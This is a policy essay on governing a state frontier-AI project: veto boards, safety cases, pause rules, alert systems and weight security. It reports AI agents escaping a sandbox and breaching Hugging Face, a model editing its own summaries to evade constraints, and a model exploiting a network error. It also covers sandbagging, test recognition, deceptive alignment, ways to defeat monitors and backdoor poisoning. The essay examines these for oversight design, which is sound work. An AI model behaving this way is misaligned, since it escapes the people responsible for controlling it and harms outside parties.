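By then the board had almost no members. It lost its quorum on 31 January 2025, and Patricia Lee has been its only member since that October, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum*. Senior staff can still demand reports from the department because a departing member delegated that power to them. But the board cannot issue formal recommendations without a quorum, according to *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), published by nuclear-news, a campaigning website that blames administrations of both parties for the empty seats.

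It would be harder to keep information from a board whose approval the project needed. Work at the weapons sites continues while the DNFSB waits for documents, whereas an AI board could withhold permission until it received them. The founding statute should say that the project may not proceed until the board votes in favour, so that a delay is never treated as approval.

### What the board would decide

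Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a civilian-led board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress. Its main powers would be to decide whether the project may train a large model at a new level of compute, and whether it may use a finished model internally for particular kinds of research. For instance, the board could allow a model to help with safety research but not with designing its successor. The project could do small training runs, such as those for finding software errors, with much less supervision.

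The board could also require reports from the technical teams and would have the same access to data centres, staff and information as contractors working on site. It could make easily reversible decisions, such as adopting a new test, by simple majority. It would need a supermajority to approve using a newly trained model inside the project or restarting training after a pause.

Hastings-Woodhouse tries to keep the board out of strategy because she doesn't want a handful of experts to control the government's most powerful technology. The board could halt a model on technical grounds, but could not decide how the country should use it against a rival. She admits that the line between technical and strategic questions is blurred. If the government wanted to use a model to forecast foreign crises, the board could measure how often it invented facts. But the forecasts might also make a rival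 feel threatened, or a forecast of war might help to cause one, and judging those risks is partly a matter of strategy.

A member can also present a strategic judgement as a technical one. Someone who fears losing a race may call weak evidence sufficient, and someone who opposes the project may never accept the evidence as good enough. Written reasons would make this easier to spot, especially if members had to estimate the step's risk before saying whether they would accept it.

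Whether to accept a 1% chance of losing control of an AI system is a question of values, and nobody elected the board. Instead of letting the board set the acceptable level of risk, as Hastings-Woodhouse suggests, legislators could set the limit in the statute and leave the board to judge whether each step stays below it. Any increase should apply only to later models, or leaders could get around a refusal by raising the limit.

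### Estimating the risk

A 1983 report by the US National Research Council, mainly about hazardous chemicals, warned against blurring the line between describing a danger as accurately as possible (risk assessment) and deciding what to do about it (risk management). That decision requires weighing the danger against the drawbacks of avoiding it. People who do both jobs may adjust their estimate of the danger to suit the decision they prefer, and outsiders may then stop trusting the estimate.

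The Council did not recommend separate staff, because people in separate offices might communicate less. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes and the pressure from foreign competition justify a separate risk monitoring team for AI, with frequent meetings to share what the safety teams have learned. Before each major step, the team would estimate the probability of each serious outcome, such as loss of control, and the overall risk of catastrophe. It would also forecast the risk several steps ahead.

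The board should look ahead because small risks add up. If a project took 20 steps and each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 18%. A board that considered each step alone might approve all 20 without deciding that 18% was acceptable. The statute should therefore limit the total risk over the life of the project as well as the risk of each step.

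Estimates of a step's risk would be weak. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can work towards such a figure from records of how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable records for advanced AI escaping control. If a project had taken 30 steps without a disaster, a statistician could say with 95% confidence only that the risk per step was below about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 safe steps. Even this assumes that the next model resembles the earlier ones, although it would be trained to be more capable.

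Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that experts and professional forecasters disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe, but she expects estimates for the next step to be more accurate than long-range ones. She thinks the team might eventually use the project's own models as forecasters if the board agrees. The team should not rely on a model to judge its own safety, since a deceptive model could give a false answer.

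An honest estimate of a step's risk might range from 0.1% to 10%. If the legal limit were 1%, the board would need to know whether to apply it to the middle of the range or the top. Applying it to the top is more cautious, but the board would then have to refuse some steps because their risk is uncertain, which could stop the project for years.

### Who counts as an expert

AI safety has no established profession from which to choose board members, as nuclear safety does. Many leading machine-learning researchers have never studied catastrophic risk. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic AI safety ideas, and those who had saw the risk differently from those who had not. She would choose members for their knowledge of loss of control and severe misuse rather than their publication record.

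This method may select people who already worry about AI. The survey cannot show whether learning the arguments changes people's minds or whether people with certain views are more likely to seek them out. A mixed board would be easier to defend, and might include a researcher who studies loss of control, someone who has trained large models and an engineer who has tested weapons or aircraft. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests looking for specialists in testing defence technology, for example at DARPA.

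The project could also capture the board, meaning that members come to share the outlook of the people they oversee. The field is small, and the project may already have recruited most of the leading companies' staff. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests looking to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and to independent groups such as METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, and Redwood Research. But METR has also evaluated models for OpenAI and Anthropic, which might become the project's contractors. Members should hold no shares in contractors and should be barred from working for them for some years after leaving the board. The board also needs its own technical staff, or it will depend on the project to interpret every test result.

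### Five seats and four votes

Hastings-Woodhouse does not specify the size of her board or the supermajority it would need. Suppose it had five seats, with at most three members from one party, like the DNFSB, and required a two-thirds vote for major steps. Approval would then take four votes, so a party with three members could not approve a step alone, and any two members could block it.

Requiring four of five votes to approve a step reduces dangerous approvals but causes many more unnecessary refusals. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of misjudging a case, independently of the others. Under a simple majority, the board would approve about 16% of unsafe steps and refuse about 16% of safe ones. With four votes required, it would approve only 3% of unsafe steps but refuse 47% of safe ones. That is a reasonable trade if a refusal delays the project by a few weeks and a wrong approval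 could do irreversible harm. In practice, members would read the same safety case and might make the same mistake, so the protection would be weaker than in this calculation.

Empty seats can undo the rule, depending on how the statute defines two thirds.

| Members in office | Votes needed, counting only members in office | Votes needed, counting all five seats |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
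| 3 | 2 | 4, so the board cannot approve anything |

If the statute counted only members in office, a single vacancy could let three members of one party approve a step alone. Counting all five seats is safer, because a president who left two seats empty would then stop the project's major steps instead of removing the opposition to them.

### Removing members who refuse

The most serious threat to an American board is that the president could dismiss its members. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had five seats, staggered seven-year terms and the same three-member party limit (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026). By law, the president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired both Democratic commissioners without claiming any of these grounds, leaving the FTC with two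 Republicans (The National Law Review, *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor*, 2026). The party limit did not prevent this because it only capped how many seats one party could hold and did not require the other seats to be filled.

On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the legal protection against removal for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was unconstitutional. The FTC makes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies. The majority held that these are executive powers, so the president must be able to dismiss the people who use them. Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies with a similar structure. Trump had already fired Christopher Hanson, a member of that commission, in June 2025.

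The ruling did not settle the status of every independent body. The justices excluded the Federal Reserve and distinguished executive powers from powers only to investigate and inform. An AI board that could forbid a government training run would probably be exercising executive power. Congress might be able to protect the members of a board that only investigated and reported, but that board could not stop a training run. Giving the board more authority may therefore make it harder to protect its members from the president.

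Writing job protection into the statute anyway could backfire. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that in earlier cases it had struck out the invalid protection and left the rest of the law in place. If a court did the same here, the board would keep its power to approve training runs, but under the president's control. Congress should therefore state in the statute what happens if a court removes the protection.

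Republicans said the ruling would make agencies more accountable to voters, who elect the president, while Democrats and some former officials feared it would politicise rules in areas including nuclear energy, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The majority reasoned that when one person is in charge, people know whom to blame. That argument is weaker for a classified project, because voters might never learn that the board had refused a step or that the president had fired someone over it.

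Congress could at least make dismissals visible by requiring the president to explain each one to Congress in writing. Senate confirmation of replacements would also help, but only if senators were willing to reject a loyalist. A president with three allies on the board would need just one more vote, and could look for a sympathetic candidate from outside the party. Congress could also withhold money for the next large training run while a seat was empty, though courts might treat this as another restriction on removals.

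A coalition could avoid relying on one president by having several governments appoint the board under a treaty. If the United States appointed two of five members and its partners appointed three, neither side could reach four votes alone. The host country could still ignore a refusal, but it would have to break the treaty instead of using its ordinary power to dismiss officials.

### The European blueprint's three boards

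The blueprint for a European laboratory by Petropoulos and colleagues gives the final decision to politicians. Each member country would nominate a representative to a Member Representative Board, and a supermajority would have to approve each nominee. A country's voting weight would depend partly on how much it invested, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The European Commission might have a seat to break ties. The board would appoint the laboratory's executive director and approve significant decisions to scale up or share models, but would not handle daily management.

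The laboratory would have two expert advisory boards, but neither could stop a model that the politicians wanted to approve. The Mission Alignment Board would audit whether the laboratory was keeping to its purpose and publish part of its findings without interference from managers. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on expanding programmes and releasing models, and would help write the laboratory's safety and security rules. This board's members would be outside the executive director's authority.

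Petropoulos and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that AI is already political. They think a board that looked neutral would encourage governments to exert "backdoor influence", and prefer to have national interests in the open. This is a fair criticism of Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, in which the president might privately pressure a supposedly technical board. But openness alone would not stop the political board from approving a dangerous model to satisfy its largest investors. Members could keep the final decision but require a larger majority, with published reasons, to approve a step against the experts' advice.

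The appointment rules give the experts some independence. Members of both boards would serve staggered terms, so governments could not replace everyone at once. On the Mission Alignment Board, departing members would propose successors for the politicians to approve. This makes it harder for governments to pack the board, but members could keep choosing people who agree with them. The Scaling and Deployment Board would audit how well the laboratory followed safety rules that the board itself had helped to write, so the Mission Alignment Board would be better placed to do that audit.

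The blueprint also calls for a Responsible Governance Plan that would add checks when models reached specified capability levels. The founders could use it to turn the Scaling and Deployment Board's advice into a veto once a model could, for example, automate most AI research. This would let the laboratory work quickly on less dangerous models. The member countries would need to agree on the trigger and its tests early, since politicians would have more reason to keep the final say once a powerful model was close.

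## Testing, approving and pausing each model

A board with the power to refuse needs fixed points at which the project must ask for approval. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests four for each large model: before pre-training, after pre-training, before internal deployment and before each new permission. At each point, the project can proceed only if a supermajority of the board accepts the technical teams' safety case. On the five-seat board in the earlier example, that would take four votes.

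In pre-training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text and other data. Post-training turns that model into something people can use. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The finished model may work as an agent, taking actions such as running code or using websites.

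### Four checkpoints

Hastings-Woodhouse describes the decisions and asks for an emergency plan in each safety case, but she doesn't specify most of the evidence required. The table lists evidence a board could demand.

| Checkpoint | Question for the board | Evidence due |
|---|---|---|
| Before pre-training | May the project train a model of this size? | Forecasts from smaller models, the site's security, and the test results that would stop the run |
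| After pre-training | May post-training begin? | Tests for dangerous skills, a comparison with the forecasts, and a review of the training tasks and graders |
| Before internal deployment | Who may use the model, and for what? | Tests of the finished model, trials of the monitoring system and an emergency plan |
| Before each new permission | May the model also use this network, dataset or computing power? | Its record so far and the worst it could do with the new access |

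Suppose a project wants to replace its current model with one that uses ten times as much effective compute, which is compute adjusted for improvements in training methods. A refusal costs least at the first checkpoint, before training starts. If the run costs $1 billion, a refusal then loses only the planning work, but a refusal some months later leaves the project with a $1 billion model that nobody may use. Officials will press hard to avoid that, so the board should settle the stopping conditions before the money is spent. It will have only forecasts to go on, because the model won't exist yet.

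The second checkpoint is a chance to test those forecasts. If the model is far better than expected at finding software flaws, for example, the forecasting error matters as much as the score, because later approvals will rely on the same methods. The board should then hold the model until the staff can explain the error.

One vote at this point is not enough, because reinforcement learning can keep adding dangerous skills for weeks or months. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, took a similar view in September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which recommends structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. A state project could split post-training into stages of a few weeks and require a vote on each.

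Approval for internal deployment should specify the use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a safety case as covering deployment "in a given way", so one for letting 20 researchers ask the model questions doesn't cover letting it run experiments overnight. Companies have begun to add formal steps before internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a safety review before a model advances to each new stage. The company's global affairs chief, Lehane, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that it also required an alignment evaluation before deploying its Astra model more widely among its own staff. But the risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cover only some internal deployments, those where a model might get around human oversight. A state project that never released its best model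 would need to assess every internal deployment.

The fourth checkpoint could overwhelm a small board, because a large project might start thousands of research jobs a week. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model works as an agent. A board could approve standard safety cases, such as one for running code without network access, and let staff check that each job fits one. It would then vote only on exceptions and the largest steps, such as a model's first access to the internet or its first role in training a successor.

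A company's managers usually keep the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a post on LessWrong, proposes a stricter rule under which four groups would all have to approve a risky deployment or further development past a checkpoint, and any one of them could halt work in an emergency. The post cites the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers could advise against the launch but not prevent it. Both the four-group rule and a supermajority requirement make it easier to stop than to continue.

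### Reports between checkpoints

A dangerous ability may appear between two votes. Hastings-Woodhouse would require the technical teams to report at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and whenever effective compute has grown by a set factor. They would also report whenever a model shows a capability on a list of tripwires drawn up in advance.

Scheduled reports catch changes that require no new training, such as better tools that let an old model do more. The compute trigger makes reports due sooner when the project grows quickly. Under the company policies that Hastings-Woodhouse reviewed in 2025, OpenAI tested its models at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. For a model with ten times its predecessor's effective compute, OpenAI's rule would produce three reports along the way, at two, four and eight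 times, while the other two rules would produce one each.

At the rates given earlier, growth in training compute and savings from better methods together multiply effective compute by 12 to 15 a year. On those past trends, effective compute doubles roughly every three months, so the doubling trigger and the quarterly trigger would occur about equally often unless progress sped up or slowed down.

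Tripwires are meant to catch surprises, but they work only if the list of them is specific. A tripwire such as "breaks into this test network unaided in three of ten attempts" avoids the argument people would have each time over whether a model "can assist with cyberattacks". Biden's 2023 reporting order did not require particular tests or name the capabilities to report. Company policies were also vague. In early 2025, for example, Elon Musk's company xAI had named the tests it would use but not the scores that would matter.

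Companies typically test for dangerous capabilities during training and before and after deployment, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Many of the tests measure skills far below the level that would cause a catastrophe. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to develop "limit evals", expensive tests of whether a model could actually cause large-scale damage. A project could tie its halting rules to limit evals and use cheaper tests for early warnings.

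The score that triggers a report should be well below the one that stops the work, because people need time to respond. Suppose the board will halt any model that completes 60% of a set of cyberattack exercises, and the model's score rises by 5 points a week. Staff test it every two weeks and need another two weeks to strengthen security. A model that scores just below the reporting threshold could then gain 20 points before the new protections are in place. If tests can also underestimate the score by 10 points, the reporting threshold should be 30%.

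A model's capabilities could still jump past both thresholds between tests. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore set the reporting thresholds very conservatively until researchers know more about measuring these capabilities.

### A short safety case

Anthropic published sketches of safety cases in 2024 and said a full one could be hundreds of pages long. Its researchers thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible. They aimed for an argument that others could check, ideally one that put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

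Suppose the project wants its new model to write and run code on research computers, and must argue that the model will not subvert its safeguards. The case could rest on four claims that Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, agreed to assess at OpenAI in November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the claims. The evidence and weaknesses in the table are illustrative.

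| Claim | Possible evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | A review of tasks, graders and training records | Cheating that earned rewards and that reviewers missed |
| Demanding tests do not provoke subversion | Many staged chances to cheat or escape | A model that recognises the tests |
| The model has not attempted subversion in internal use | Logs of its everyday work | A short history or incomplete logs |
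| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt | Trials with planted examples | A model that plans without writing its reasoning down |

A new model has no history of internal use, so the board lacks evidence for the third claim when it first needs it. At that checkpoint the case depends on the other claims, which is a good reason to start with a few users and narrow permissions. The board can add users and broaden permissions as the logs accumulate.

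The claims can also fail together. If the tests and the monitors each miss 10% of deceptive models, and their misses are independent, only 1% of deceptive models would get past both. But a model that could tell when people were watching might defeat both, and the figure would then be closer to 10%.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies safety-case methods from safety-critical industries to frontier AI. Its worked case covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. The two dangers need different evidence. A project can argue that a model lacks the knowledge to help build a weapon, but when it argues that a model is not deceptive, it has to allow for the possibility that the model is trying to pass the tests.

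### Models that recognise tests

Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can distinguish testing from deployment and may deliberately do badly on capability tests, a behaviour researchers call sandbagging. By September 2026, OpenAI had guidelines for handling this problem during everyday training. They recommend that developers track whether models recognise tests, and that developers set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

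Tests can provide much less evidence if the model recognises them. If a model gets 1,000 staged chances to subvert its safeguards and takes none, staff can be 95% confident that it would do so less than about 0.3% of the time. But if it recognised 900 of those chances as tests, only 100 are informative, and the limit rises to about 3%. Staff may not know which 100, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

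OpenAI also recommends that automated graders never see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If training punished suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to hide it, and monitors would lose some of their best evidence. The guidelines also call for records that nobody can alter afterwards. A safety case can't rely on notes that the model is able to rewrite. One unreleased OpenAI model changed the summaries it used to continue its own work so that it could disregard its usual constraints. OpenAI found 27 such edits, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

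### When no safety case is possible

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It says the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Its guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

Today a developer can sometimes argue that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, or that isolation and monitoring would stop it if it tried. These arguments weaken as models improve. Eventually the developer would have to show that a model able to defeat the controls would not do so, and nobody knows how to show that reliably. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions two possible ways: a thorough understanding of the model's internal workings, and formal mathematical proofs. She acknowledges that full safety cases are not yet possible for models much more advanced than today's.

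She would keep the standard anyway and accept that the project will probably have to pause. Clear evidence that researchers could not develop reliable tests in time would also be a reason to stop making models more capable. A standard nobody can meet amounts to a ban, as MAGIC's burden of proof does, and the legislators who set up the board may not have intended one.

Legislators should therefore decide in the founding statute what the board does when the evidence is inadequate. They could let the board accept weaker documentation for reversible steps, such as a test on isolated computers, but require full documentation before a model helps to design its successor. This exception would let some research continue, but it would also give managers a constant incentive to describe their next step as reversible.

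### A pause by the clock

Suppose a technician sees at two in the morning that a model in training is trying to break out of its sandbox, the isolated environment where it runs code. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's preferred rule, even the most junior member of the technical staff can have the run stopped at once. The clock times below illustrate how her procedure might work.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
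| 02:00 | The technician alerts the duty officer, who halts the run |
| By 03:00 | A written justification reaches the compliance and risk monitoring teams |
| By about 08:00 | If the threat seems credible, the board and a senior official in the executive branch receive it |
| Following days or weeks | Staff investigate and prepare a safety case for resuming |
| Restart | A supermajority of the board approves |

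The technician would have to convince only the duty officer that a halt is needed. Senior staff would take turns as duty officer and have no contact with the model while in the role, in case it had become persuasive enough to talk them out of a halt.

Hastings-Woodhouse requires increasingly senior approval for longer pauses, but doesn't say what happens if nobody responds to a request for approval overnight. A manager could argue that the pause had lapsed. The rules should keep the run stopped until a named person lifts the pause. They should also let the review teams quickly end a pause caused by a clear false alarm, since requiring a full safety case after every mistaken alert would discourage people from raising alerts.

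OpenAI's rule gives staff more time before they act. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and staff should then pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A suspicious run could therefore continue for about an hour. Halting a run before checking the alert is worth the extra interruptions only if that hour might matter. It might if an AI system could improve itself to far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes, which Hastings-Woodhouse considers speculative but not refuted.

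The halt itself can be fast. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that gives each research job an identification number and checks it whenever the job requests output from a model. Once someone cancels the number, the job stops receiving output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it refuses every request. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the research program may keep running without the model. Such a system could not stop a copy of the model already running on someone else's computers.

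Political leaders can also order a halt, for example when a rival state threatens to attack because of the project's progress. Hastings-Woodhouse would let the president do so immediately. Because she would also cut the data centres off from outside networks, the president could not use a remote switch and would have to give the order to the duty officer. The same isolation would stop partner governments from remotely using the shutdown switches MacAskill proposes for them, so they might need their own people on site.

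### Emergency alerts

Routine reports can go through ordinary channels, but news of a model's escape attempt needs a faster one. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes copying CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

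According to a 1979 description, any government official could write a CRITIC message. The National Security Agency then sent it to all recipients at once, ahead of less urgent traffic. The State Department still runs exercises in which staff try to deliver a message in under ten minutes. An AI project would need to give contractors the right to send alerts too, because they might notice a problem first.

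Recipients also need to know what to do with the alert. A president who learned at four in the morning that a model had "attempted to exfiltrate its weights" might have no idea whether to shut down a data centre. Each alert should say whether the run has stopped, whether the model could have reached outside systems and which decision, if any, is urgent. Drills should test the decision as well as the delivery. (The project would also need a plan for telling rival states about a long pause.)

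### Sabotage and false alarms

An employee who can stop a training run might do so for bad reasons, such as to help a foreign government they secretly work for. For projects worried about this, Hastings-Woodhouse offers an alternative in which staff can only request a pause and the compliance or risk monitoring team must answer quickly. She thinks it is more cautious to let staff pause a run immediately, and to limit the damage from misuse by requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour.

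The damage from mistaken or malicious halts would probably be modest. If 500 people could halt a run and each did so by mistake once every five years, the project would have 100 false halts a year. At three hours each, including the restart, these would take up about 3% of the year. A saboteur who halted the run every day would soon attract attention. A bigger danger is that managers start to treat honest warnings as sabotage, so an independent auditor should judge accusations of bad faith.

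Other industries have accepted this trade-off. Workers on Toyota's production lines can pull a cord that stops the line when they see a problem. After several fatal accidents in the 1970s, airlines began training junior crew to challenge their captains. Many construction and manufacturing firms let employees refuse dangerous work, although this is a weaker right because their coworkers can carry on.

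Automated monitors can produce far more false alarms than people can review. Suppose a system checks a million agent sessions a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand. If each of the 1,000 false alerts took half an hour to review, the project would need more than 60 people working on them full time. Staff who face that many alerts start to dismiss them without checking.

OpenAI filters its alerts through three layers, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, other models review its reasoning and actions, and investigative agents read the full transcript and decide whether to call a person. If the second and third layers each dismissed 90% of the false alerts in the example, only ten a day would reach people. But if each of the three layers also missed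 5% of real incidents, the system would miss about 14% overall. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how often Control Room stops jobs or how many of those stops follow false alerts, so outsiders cannot judge the balance between false alerts and missed incidents.

### Restarting after a pause

During a pause, the pressure to restart grows every day. A project that spent €25 billion on data centres, the sum in the European blueprint, and spread the cost over four years would lose about €17 million for every day the equipment sat idle. It could reduce the waste by using the equipment for smaller experiments and safety research.

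A restart case should include an explanation of what went wrong, evidence that the correction works and a plan for what staff will do if the problem returns. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that quick patches can make bad behaviour worse. For instance, if developers train a model on the exact test it failed, it may learn to pass that test but still misbehave elsewhere. The board should therefore ask for results from tests that the developers did not use to make the correction.

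The project should write down the conditions for restarting before a pause begins. If its leaders wait until the pause to define adequate safeguards, they can define them as whatever they have already built.

### When AI does the research

A project's own models may eventually do much of its research. In September 2026, two companies self-reported progress towards this. Anthropic said in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

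The share of research that AI does is a poor guide to how fast research is going. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would move only about 1.35 times as fast as before. At 90% it would move ten times as fast, and at about 97%, 30 times as fast. Because the last few percentage points add the most speed, a project that tracked only the share might notice the acceleration too late.

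Hastings-Woodhouse would require a board-approved plan for automated research, with a hard limit on how much the research could speed up, so that people could keep up with what the AI systems were doing. If research went 30 times faster, she argues, checking it could take at least 30 times as many hours. If a month's research now takes 1,000 hours to review, or about six full-time reviewers, a month's research at 30 times the speed would take 30,000 hours, or nearly 190 reviewers.

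Reviewers could check only a sample, or use AI to help them. Sampling works for common errors but may miss a single planted flaw, and an AI reviewer may have the same weaknesses as the AI it is checking. The board could base the speed limit on how much the available staff can check. If the project could triple its reviewers and trustworthy tools doubled the amount each could check, research should go no more than six times as fast as before.

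The board should also shorten the reporting interval as research accelerates. If research moved at 30 times the old pace, a quarterly report would cover progress that used to take more than seven years.

The plan would also set limits on the authority that people may delegate to AI systems. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't list them, but the board could start by forbidding a model to:

- approve its own permissions or those of its successor
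- start a large training run
- change the monitoring system, the graders or its own records
- decide whether an alert about its own behaviour is false

She also wants a list of safety research for the AI systems to work on. Without one, managers would tend to assign the systems to capabilities research, where progress is easier to measure. The project could reserve a fixed share of automated research for safety, much as the European blueprint reserves 25% of spending for foundational work.

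### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation got past the restrictions meant to keep them off the internet. They exploited weaknesses in shared research infrastructure, set up unauthorised ways to communicate and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report on the incident.

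When OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay was an easy test because the engineers knew what had happened, but the system also detected a real incident that September, when a model in training exploited a network error to reach the internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

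The attack and early signs that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities led OpenAI to slow down. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the largest planned run would stay on hold, and the company restarted it on 28 August. During the hold, staff used smaller training runs to test the safeguards. Help Net Security reported that the expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

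After the September incident, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again. Reuters reported that the company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, said in August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

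These companies stopped without any law forcing them to, but each decided for itself when to stop and when the evidence was good enough to restart. In February 2026 Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A company could therefore continue development in a close race, when mistakes are most likely.

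### What a state project would have done differently

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's design, the board would have voted before the July agents received access to tools and shared computers, if the rules counted a test as a new permission. Her checkpoints don't clearly cover tests. The founding statute should cover them, because an evaluation of hacking skills gives a model both a hacking task and the means to carry it out. Even then, the board might have approved the evaluation, because its members would have had to notice weaknesses in the shared infrastructure that OpenAI's own engineers had missed.

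Once the agents escaped, a technician could have stopped them, but a technician, a board vote or an emergency alert can only help if someone detects the problem. The project would have needed the monitoring that OpenAI added after the attack, and the board could have made it a condition of the evaluation. Requiring this monitoring is the clearest improvement the design offers, though a company could require it too.

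The restart would have differed more, because a board outside the development teams, deciding by supermajority, would have replaced the managers who wanted to resume as the judge of the new safeguards in August. The response to GPT-6.1 Astra would also have had to go beyond shelving it. A company can stop a release and keep using the model internally, but the board would have had to decide whether a model that exceeded its authority in tests should keep any permissions.

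A state project might have been less open about what had happened. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, Hugging Face revealed the July attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported similar incidents only months afterwards. A classified project could keep such an incident secret for years, so other developers would not learn from it.

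OpenAI opposes giving a government body the power that Hastings-Woodhouse wants for her board. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by thezvi, reports that under the company's proposal for federal rules, the government's testing centre would evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but could not approve or block their deployment. OpenAI has since suggested that developers agree on shared capability limits and exceed each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, says the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not say where the limit would be or how a developer would pass.

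Shared limits address the competitive pressure that led Anthropic to weaken its pledge. A single national project would remove that pressure within the country, so it could apply one set of halting rules to all frontier work there. It would still face foreign rivals, and a president who believed they were close could press the board for the same exception that Anthropic gave itself.

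## Protecting model weights, data centres and staff access

A safety board can stop the project's own models, but it has no control over a stolen copy. The project therefore needs protection from foreign intelligence services and from some people with authorised access, including its own staff and the governments that own it.

### What an attacker might want

A thief who takes a model's weights can use the model at once and needs only enough chips to run it. Stolen training methods take longer to become useful, but they can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival that stole two years of improvements could match its previous performance with about an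 eighth of the compute.

Methods are also harder to guard than weights. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS, points out that weights fill terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation. But experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

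Some attackers would rather corrupt the model than copy it, perhaps by planting examples in its training data that make it misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears in its input. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose holding all outside data in a separate area until software has screened it and people have reviewed anything suspicious. They admit that the best available screening would not stop a sophisticated attacker. Isolating the network doesn't solve this either, because the project itself brings in the data.

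The model itself may also attack the project, by sabotaging research or trying to copy itself out. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues treats such a model as a kind of insider. Most defences against spies also work against it, but the draft includes none designed specifically for it.

Member governments are the hardest to defend against, because they have legal access and each data centre is on one government's territory. Physical barriers will not keep out the host country's army, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include military takeover in their list of 44 ways to obtain AI methods.

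### Five security levels

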